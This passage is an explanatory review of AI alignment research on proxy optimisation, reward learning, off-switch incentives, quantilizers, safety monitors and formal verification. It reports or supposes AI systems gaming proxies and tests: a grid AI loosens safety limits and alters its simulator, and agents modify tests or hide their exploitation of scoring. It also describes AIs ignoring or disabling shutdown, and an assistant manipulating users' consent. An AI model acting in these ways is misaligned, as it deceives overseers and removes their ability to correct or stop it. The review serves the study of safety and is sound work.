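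### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The AI's goal is a proxy that depends on some of these attributes and ignores the others. Resources are limited, so at some point the AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

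Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the AI's score ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the AI could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the four attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can fall below 0. As the AI raises revenue and quality, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. The AI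 then continues until revenue and quality reach 7.1 and the other two reach 0, and the total falls to 14.1. Anyone who checked the results while the total was still rising would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

A further theorem assumes compactness, which means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the total value stays above a fixed level. Under this assumption, optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

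In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is too weak to explain the harm, because it also holds in cases where a lower limit on the omitted attribute protects people. In his example, the world contains happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the true value is x + y, and the AI maximises only happiness. This leaves the world with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds wherever the world started, but the true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

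He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. An AI can do great harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, actual balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. In that case, an AI that reaches the optimum of its proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose the town's AI minimises costs and its goal omits water purity. The condition holds if no saving could make up for the most contaminated water possible, which is easy to accept. It requires only a ranking of states, so it does not assume that value has a precise numerical scale.

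Neth's result is more convincing than the original theorem, but it shares two of its limits. It concerns the end of the optimisation and doesn't show how soon things get worse. It also covers only proxies that ignore some attribute entirely, but a proxy may include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly.

### Misjudging a single outcome

Cross and colleagues consider an AI whose values are much closer to people's. Let f(x) be the value that people give to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value that the AI gives to it. An optimiser with power k turns g into a probability distribution over states, and as k grows, the distribution concentrates on the states that g rates highest. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which starts from an initial distribution p and makes the probability of each state proportional to

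$$p(x)\, e^{k\,g(x)}$$

Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and initial distribution, unlimited optimising power brings expected human value down to η or below. If η is the value of the worst state, they call g catastrophic.

The AI at their railway junction agrees with people about three of the four switch settings but values the crash at 1.0 instead of 0. Suppose all settings are equally likely at first, and compare this AI with one that values the crash at 0.85:

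| Optimising power k | Expected human value if the AI values the crash at 1.0 | Expected human value if the AI values the crash at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

Both AIs are badly wrong about the crash, but only one of them prefers it to every alternative, so stronger optimisation makes that AI's result worse and the other's better.

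Their theorems show how strict a test of the AI's values must be to rule out a catastrophe. Suppose there are finitely many states, and the test guarantees that the AI disagrees with people about at most a share β of them. If people regard no state as perfect (worth exactly 1), then a catastrophic g can pass the test whenever β is large enough to allow a single error (Theorem 4.1). A single error is one state in four with two switches, and about one in a million with 20.

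The requirement is less severe if people regard some states as perfect. As long as people assign at least three different values to states, a catastrophic g must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other (Theorem 4.2). If half of the million settings were perfect, the AI would have to be wrong about more than half of them. A goal that many outcomes fully satisfy is therefore much more robust than one with a single best outcome.

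In a world with continuously varying states, no such test is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic g. For any chosen tolerance and any chosen share of states below 100%, Cross and colleagues construct such a g that stays within that tolerance of people's values across that share of states. It roughly copies people's values but adds a thin spike at the worst state, so the AI considers that state the best.

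A spike thin enough to escape the test is also hard for the AI to find. If it covers a billionth of all states, an AI that tried states at random would need about a billion attempts on average to hit it. An AI that improved its plans in small steps would have nothing to guide it towards the spike until it was already close. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited optimising power.

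A third set of results concerns an AI that cares about all the same attributes as people but weighs them differently. Such an AI always ends up in a state where it could not improve one attribute without worsening another. Some AI of this kind will bring human value down to η if and only if one of these states is worth η or less to people. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. However, Cross and colleagues note that reaching the worst possible state in this way requires an unusually shaped set of options.

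They acknowledge that they have proved only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Training seems to favour simple functions, which might make spikes unlikely, but they note that the probability of a given function depends on how one measures simplicity.

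This caveat greatly weakens the theorems' case against an AI whose errors are few and scattered, but it is less reassuring about systematic errors. An AI that has never learned about lead overrates every state in which clear water contains lead. These errors are not confined to a strange spike, and a modest search for cheap, clear water could find such a state. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation itself, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random among the highest-scoring actions.

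### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse the question by how much information about people's values a goal contains. They consider goals that judge outcomes, not the actions that produced them, and compare two robots that act in ignorance of those values. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it. Ignorance is much worse when combined with competence, and they define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below some threshold between those of these two outcomes.

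Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its goal rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

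Their main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's values that a safe goal must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\|\, v)$$

Here V† is the threshold for a catastrophe, and v is slightly above the value that a capable AI achieves with an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. A capable AI would bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The designers do not know which outcomes will be possible, so they must in effect list about 1/p safe ones in case most are out of reach.

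With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the goal must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. They treat an outcome as the full record of everything the AI will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and suggest that the list might need millions or billions of these records.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, an AI that learned that lead is bad in one street's water would learn nothing about lead in the next street's water. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and p is the chance of reaching the easiest group. They argue that p would still be tiny, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are about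 equally attainable in any given environment.

That assumption is hard to accept for broad groups. Any exact record of the town's sensor readings is extremely unlikely, but in most environments a capable AI could find some way to get clean water to every tap. If p is 0.9, the minimum in the example falls from 2.3 billion bits to 2.6 bits. The theorem is therefore a weak result about an AI that generalises as people do, though it is a strong one if the AI cannot generalise from one outcome to another.

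Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can be both safe and useful. They penalise the AI for moving away from the harmless policies that someone without any information would choose, and a number λ sets how strongly it optimises despite the penalty. However few bits people supply, some goal within that limit, with some value of λ, does better than the harmless policies alone. They call this result Goldilocks' law. The proof requires only that some of the harmless policies turn out better than others, so that a slight push towards the better ones helps. The law is also an existence result, and it does not specify which λ to use or guarantee a large improvement.

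Both results concern a goal fixed before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with frozen parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise its goal once deployed, and the paper leaves open when it is safe.

### Treating means as ends

A small error can do severe harm without an enormous search. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by the same three researchers, gives an example with a three-state model. In terms of the town, suppose that ordinary days are worth 0 points and each has a 1 per cent chance of bringing an opportunity to drain and clean the reservoir. A day with the reservoir drained is worth −1 point. Refilling it the next day is worth 100 points, and then ordinary days return. The best policy takes every opportunity and refills the reservoir at once, which gains 99 points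 every 102 days on average, or 0.97 per day.

Suppose the AI sees that people approve of draining the reservoir and learns that a drained reservoir is worth 5 points a day in itself. Under its learned values, the policy that is actually best earns about 1.03 points a day, while keeping the reservoir drained forever earns 5. The AI therefore never refills it, and the town loses 1 point every day, the worst possible average. Any learned value above about 0.99 for the drained reservoir would have the same effect. The true value is −1, so an error of about 2 points is enough, even though the largest reward is 100.

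The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough. This is possible because the environment lets the AI reach what people want only occasionally but stay with the means indefinitely.

A common way of learning from human feedback produces this confusion. Raters compare short clips of behaviour, and they tend to prefer a clip that leads towards something good, even if nothing good happens in it. The method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip, so it credits the states in the clip with rewards that the raters expect later. When each clip shows a single step, the learned reward for a state equals the state's long-term value plus a constant, so the AI treats every means to a good outcome as good in itself.

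*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and a general version has not yet been proved. Still, unlike the catastrophic spikes, the ladder failure has occurred in a real training run.

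### Is value really that fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because losing one part of it could make the future worthless. For example, a future shaped by values that lacked boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's reply that such examples involve rather specific kinds of small differences. They do not show that every small change would be as bad.

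Carlsmith adds that the argument from extremal Goodhart is inconclusive. Its defenders would have to explain when and why the correlation between the two utility functions breaks down. As it stands, the argument also implies that hardly anyone could safely trust anyone else with the future, because people's values differ too. For example, classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering. Yet under extreme optimisation, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith thinks that many people would do far better than an AI with an arbitrary goal. This judgement is unproven, but it counts against the most general form of the claim.

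*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and misalignment of that degree would not be surprising. But anyone arguing that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity has to give reasons to expect much more severe misalignment.

Some small errors in an AI's values stay small under strong optimisation, but others become catastrophic. Suppose the town divides its budget among ten equally important services, and the value of each service grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it. An AI that gives one service 10 per cent too much weight wastes the equivalent of 0.04 per cent of the budget. If it gives that service double the correct weight, it wastes 2.6 per cent. These percentages are the same for a budget of a million or a trillion, so stronger optimisation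 does not make this error catastrophic. But an AI that omits one service spends nothing on it, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss is unlimited. Excessive love of green tea resembles the wrong weight, whereas Yudkowsky's example of the missing boredom resembles the omission.

The experimental evidence supports a milder claim than the theorems. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such losses grow in language models of the GPT-3 family. Neth notes that their curves resemble those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where true value first rises and then falls. These experiments confirm that optimisation can go too far, but the harm they found, such as worse answers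 from a language model, is much milder than the loss of everything people value.

More recent work describes the same problem in newer systems. Neth cites 2025 studies in which models became deceptive because users liked the results, or exploited the way they were scored on programming tasks and hid that they had done so. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on agents that modify the tests they are supposed to pass. These cases show that current models exploit flawed proxies, but they don't show how quickly the harm grows with further optimisation.

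*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) provides a theoretical link between training on human feedback and the fragility theorems. Gans treats this training as an exponential reweighting of the answers a model would already give, which has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser, and shows that it can amplify errors when the learned reward departs from true quality. But actual training uses limited optimising power, while the fragility theorems describe what happens as that power grows without limit. In the railway example, the expected value had fallen only from 0.50 to 0.38 at a power of 5, even though the AI already preferred a crash to every other outcome.

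## What uncertainty, caution and further feedback can repair

Strong optimisation does the most harm when an AI treats a doubtful score as settled. Designers could make the AI less sure of its goal, have it plan more cautiously, prove properties of its plans, or keep people correcting it. Some of these measures reduce one or more of the three errors in the gap, while others can only limit the harm the errors do. Each measure also reduces performance somewhat.

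### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function ignores lava. If the robot takes the function literally, it will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

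Inverse reward design treats the stated function as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer tends to choose functions that produce good behaviour, by her true values, in the world she has in mind. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, and x̄ the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the designer's modelled world. The probability of w is then proportional to

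$$P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot \bar x}}{Z(w)}$$

P(w) is the probability of w before the designer stated anything, and β measures how reliably she chooses good reward functions. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have stated. In a world without lava, the lava count is 0 whatever she states, so the weight on lava drops out of the fraction and the robot remains exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

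That uncertainty alone does not change the route of a robot that maximises expected reward. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, its average is 0, and the robot still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled candidate sets of weights and had the robot choose the route that does best under the worst set. This worked better when the robot took the worst set separately at each step, because no single set then needed low weights for every kind of terrain.

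In the hardest version of the experiment, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 numbers that depended on the terrain. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the one that took the stated reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

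The method mainly reduces inference error. It also helps with concept error if the new thing produces unusual sensor readings. Suppose the town's AI measures lead and knows that its designers' test data contained almost none. It can then infer that their stated goal is little evidence of what they want when lead is present, and avoid a river with high lead levels. If none of its measurements respond to lead, the method cannot help.

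The method makes the AI avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better than pessimism alone. The method also needs at least one candidate reward close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still assumes that the stated reward works nearly optimally in the training world.

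### A reason to leave the off switch alone

An AI that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an AI that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the AI off. The plan is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

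Suppose the town's AI thinks that flushing the main has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.4. If the AI waits and the person always decides correctly, only the good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.9. The incentive to wait is therefore 0.5. If p(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, the general formula is

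$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,p(U)\,U\,] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never expects to do worse by letting a rational person approve or veto its plan than by deciding for itself, and that it expects to do better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, which weakens the AI's incentive to wait. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.4e, which beats acting at once if e is below about 36 per cent. An AI that is certain the plan is good has nothing to learn from her, so it does better to act at once if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it. Sometimes this is the right policy, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

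Designers cannot solve the problem by making the AI as unsure as possible, because it would then have no idea which plan to propose. In the paper's simulations, the loss from this uncertainty was larger when the AI had more plans to choose from. The game also leaves out other sources of information. An AI with such sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues have since shown that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist being switched off.

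An AI that waits for people to decide can avoid acting on inference errors. Waiting can also prevent harm from prediction errors that people recognise. For example, a resident may know that the river is contaminated when the AI does not.

### When the truth is not among the possibilities

The AI has an incentive to wait only while it is uncertain. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a learner's estimate is guaranteed to settle on the person's true preferences only if the learner gives those preferences some probability at the start. If the true preferences are not among the possibilities it considers, more data can make it certain of something false.

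Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two possibilities, a 0.3 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, and each tail by 0.4/0.7. One head and one tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794$$

The learner now favours 0.6 by about 800 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are about 10²⁹ to 1. The learner would pay 55 pence for a ticket that returns a pound on heads. It would expect to gain an average of 5 pence per ticket, but would lose an average of 5 pence.

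The learner has applied the rules of probability correctly. Under mild conditions, Bayesian learning settles on the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For this coin, the divergence is 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, so the learner becomes certain of 0.6, although both hypotheses are wrong.

Testing each hypothesis on its own can expose the problem. If the chance of heads were 0.6, 50 or fewer heads in 100 tosses would still occur about 3 per cent of the time, but 500 or fewer in 1,000 would occur less than one time in a billion. A learner that ran this test would find that neither hypothesis fits, and could look for others. The test works only when the error shows up in the data, so it would not help with the five descriptions of the resident who buys filters, which all fit her behaviour perfectly.

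False certainty also weakens the AI's incentive to respect an off switch. If the town's AI becomes 800 to 1 sure that flushing the main is worth 1 rather than −5, waiting for the person's decision is better than acting at once only if the person errs less than about 0.6 per cent of the time.

### An off switch in a faulty system

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a faulty model can make an AI ignore an off switch altogether. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The AI does not know which case it is in but can learn this from the person's orders.

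There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI score the risky action at 54 in cases where it is really worth −50. The faulty AI prefers the risky action in both kinds of case, so it ignores every order, including an order to shut down. The disaster occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever the person does. The mistake is in how the AI's scores depend on the case, which the AI does not doubt. It is uncertain only about which case it is in.

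Carey then tries several patches. If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down when ordered, a good strategy for the person earns 0.9 points on average, but the AI may find a way to avoid the state in which the button works. If they give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly equals what the AI would otherwise have expected to earn, it leaves the button in place when avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the button apart when the parts have some small use elsewhere.

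*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, this type of value learner shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the AI knows everything the person has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Carey concludes that safety should depend on fewer assumptions. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system even if that system's values, probabilities and categories are wrong. The AI must also have no incentive to remove the module, but he leaves open how to ensure this.

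An AI may also disobey because its model of people's values leaves something out. Suppose the town's AI compares three water treatments only by their effects on clarity and taste. One is poor on both, one is middling on both and one is good on both. No weights on clarity and taste make the middling treatment the single best choice. If the residents order the AI to use it because it keeps lead from dissolving, the AI can explain the order only as a mistake, so it may disobey.

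In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human values lacked features that people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than those that followed every order. Designers who are unsure what matters should therefore err on the side of including extra features in the AI's model of values.

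Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect missing features. If a robot's model is complete and it uses the weights that make a person's order most probable, it should nearly always agree with her first order. They had a robot obey ten orders and check how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing that order alone. If it disagreed too often, it stayed obedient from then on. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

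Carey points out an error that this kind of check would miss. Suppose an AI's model represents two actions as one, and the AI performs the worse version whenever it chooses that action. Its predictions of people's orders look perfect because it cannot tell the versions apart. If the better version is shutting down, the AI passes the check and then never shuts down. The check misses this concept error because it compares people's orders with predictions made in the same faulty concepts.

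### Planning for the worst of several models

An AI can also be cautious about its predictions. Robust planning scores each plan in several models of the world and chooses the one with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} J_m(\pi)$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of models and J_m(π) is the value of policy π in model m. Suppose the town's AI considers three possibilities for the new river:

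| Plan | River is clean (60%) | River is cloudy (30%) | River contains lead (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw water from the river | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Stay with the reservoir | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

An AI that maximises the average score chooses the river, while a robust planner chooses the reservoir. If the probabilities are right, choosing the reservoir lowers the town's average score by 1.4 points and removes a 10 per cent chance of poisoned water.

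If the actual world is one of the models in the set, the plan's average result will be no worse than the worst average that any of those models predicts for it. Robust planning can therefore limit the harm from prediction error, but only for possibilities that somebody has included. Without the lead column, for example, the robust planner would also choose the river.

A larger set of models covers more possibilities but can make the rule less useful. If the AI adds a model in which an earthquake destroys the whole supply, both plans have a worst case of 0, and the rule no longer favours either. Another cautious policy is to plan no further ahead than the safe horizon, but this ignores later effects.

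### Choosing at random from the better plans

Designers can also limit how hard the AI searches for a high score. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans that experienced water engineers might suggest. It ranks them by its own scores and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

This rule makes any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm can also grow by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' plans would cause a disaster. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent will cause a disaster at most 1 per cent of the time. An AI that always picks the highest-scoring plan could cause one every time if it badly overrates a disastrous plan.

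Choosing at random from the high-scoring plans can be only modestly worse than choosing the highest-scoring one. In the earlier example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans was actually 2.3 points better than the average plan. A random choice from the top 1 per cent is 1.9 points better on average, and one from the top 10 per cent is 1.2 points better. This fits Marklund and colleagues' finding that limited capability can be both safe and useful.

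Quantilizers limit how far optimisation can exploit errors that are rare among ordinary plans, but they do not correct any of the three errors. If the engineers knew nothing about lead and a fifth of their plans left it in the water, the 1/q factor would allow a quantilizer to pick a poisonous plan every time. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If harm depends on how ten choices combine, and the AI picks from the top 1 per cent each time, a harmful combination can become 100¹⁰ times as likely.

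### Correcting safety estimates during operation

An AI could reserve its caution for situations in which its model has recently been wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this on robots. Their robot's world model compresses what the cameras show into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next one. A learned function V estimates how safe each latent state is. After every step, the robot measures how far its prediction ẑ was from the state z that it infers from the new images. It uses recent errors to set a radius q and judges the next prediction by the least safe state within that radius:

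$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

If this value is too low, the robot switches from its usual policy to a backup. The radius tends to grow, up to a fixed maximum, when predictions fail and to shrink when they succeed.

In a simulation, a car drove over a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. A rival method measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differed. The predictions stayed similar because they were all wrong in the same way, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method responded to the prediction errors as soon as the car reached the patch, and steered it away from the obstacle. Robust planning with several learned models has a similar weakness, since all the models may make the same mistake.

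In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary model errors, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. They then changed the model's time step or delayed its camera images. Their method had the highest success rate in these tests, but the competing method that measures disagreement had fewer failures, because its robot often stalled.

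They also replayed recordings on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received delayed images, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method.

The method left more tasks unfinished when the model was badly wrong. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task matters less than a failure, because the robot can still try again. The method also took about 40 milliseconds of computation per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other methods.

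The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. With the settings for the simulated arm, it ensures that in at least 95 per cent of comparable episodes, the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 0.3 + 17/T of the steps, where T is the number of steps in the episode. In an episode of 100 steps, the error could therefore exceed the radius in up to 47 per cent of them. The theorem covers prediction errors, not accidents. It also assumes that new episodes resemble the ones used for calibration, which may not hold once the safety system starts to intervene.

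Like the coin learner's test of each hypothesis, this method works only when errors show up in the observations. It reduces the harm from prediction error, but if none of the town's sensors responds to lead, the AI could keep predicting their readings perfectly while the water becomes poisonous.

### Proving that a plan is safe

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets a requirement instead of relying on tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same for AI systems. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable results, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that model. The model may leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should overstate the range of possible effects so that the range includes what actually happens.

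The guarantee covers what follows from the model. Suppose the verifier proves that a treatment plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of putting too much lead in the water, for any rate of pipe corrosion within a given range. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the actual pipes corrode faster or that the model is wrong in some other relevant way, the total risk could be slightly above 1 per cent. In general,

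$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the model's assumptions fail})$$

where ε is the limit in the proof. A proof can rule out mistakes in calculating a plan's consequences within the model, but it leaves the three errors in place. A wider range of corrosion rates would protect against more prediction errors, but the verifier would then reject some plans that are actually safe.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, engineers could not collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one proposal involving biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Yu (2026) warns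 in the review *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation and later updates.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, replies that critics overstate what the proposal promises. A specification can allow a small probability of harm, and a verifier can provide something weaker than a full formal proof. This answers the objection that the proposal demands perfection, but it does not explain how to find a trustworthy limit on the probability of harm when the model may describe the world wrongly.

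That difficulty is greatest when the AI's actions affect people's minds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, asks how anyone could build a model that reliably covers every way a person might react. A value-learning AI may need such a model because it both learns from people and influences them.

In another comment on the essay, a reader praises plans to monitor systems during operation, but says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions do, and monitoring can reveal when they fail. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further, proposing that agents refine a model while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It presents this as a vision, with early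 results on parts of the problem.

Proof is most promising for software, because a program is already a formal object and the model can closely match it. In a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in this direction. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the broader aim of using advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so building agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA explained that it had dropped plans to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models had improved so fast that it expected them to gain many of the necessary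 abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, the programme's director, set out its new direction in May in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann also reported that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has cancelled a second round of funding for projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure.

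The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among many possible applications, but success in cybersecurity would not show that anyone can model a town's pipes and residents well enough. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check, as AI takes over the search for proofs. The plans therefore include tools for finding hidden assumptions and comparing new observations with the model.

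### Correction that continues after deployment

People can reduce all three errors by continuing to correct the AI. New measurements can improve its predictions, and new judgements can improve its learned values. People can also supply a missing concept or, as in concept extrapolation, choose between two possible extensions of an old one.

Spizzirri argues that no fixed specification of values can replace this process. His arguments include Berlin's claim that basic values have no common measure and David Hume's point that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. A person who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, and a record of the choice isn't enough to tell which.

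He also argues that an AI changes the world for which people specified their values. Suppose designers tell an assistant to get users' consent before important actions, and define consent as explicit approval. After months of friendly conversation, users may approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still satisfies the definition, but the approval may now result from manipulation.

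Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine one another. Engineers can respect conflicting values by scoring several objectives separately, but this assumes that each objective keeps its meaning while the AI changes the world. He thinks the problem begins when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

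His argument does not prove that every fixed specification must fail, and he leaves open whether a better alternative can be built. But there is a strong case for allowing revision. If the town's AI could never change a definition of clean water written before anyone knew about lead, the definition would stay wrong even after people learned about it.

Revision creates another risk, because the AI can influence the people who correct it. In the consent example, the users' trust would affect their later feedback as well as their approval. Hibbard's proposal to use people's judgements from before the system began would remove the incentive to influence them, but it would also prevent the standard from changing, which Spizzirri warns against. A compromise is to accept corrections only from people the AI has little contact with, such as staff at an outside laboratory. This would make feedback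 slower and more expensive, and outsiders might not know what the residents value.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Correcting an AI after a mistake does little good if the mistake is permanent. In the earlier example of two wells, one is safe and the other has a 1 per cent chance each day of permanently contaminating the supply. The dangerous well has about a 60 per cent chance of going 50 days without contamination, so 50 clean days raise the odds that a well is safe by a factor of only about 1.65. If nobody tests the well itself, the first conclusive evidence that it is dangerous will be the contamination.

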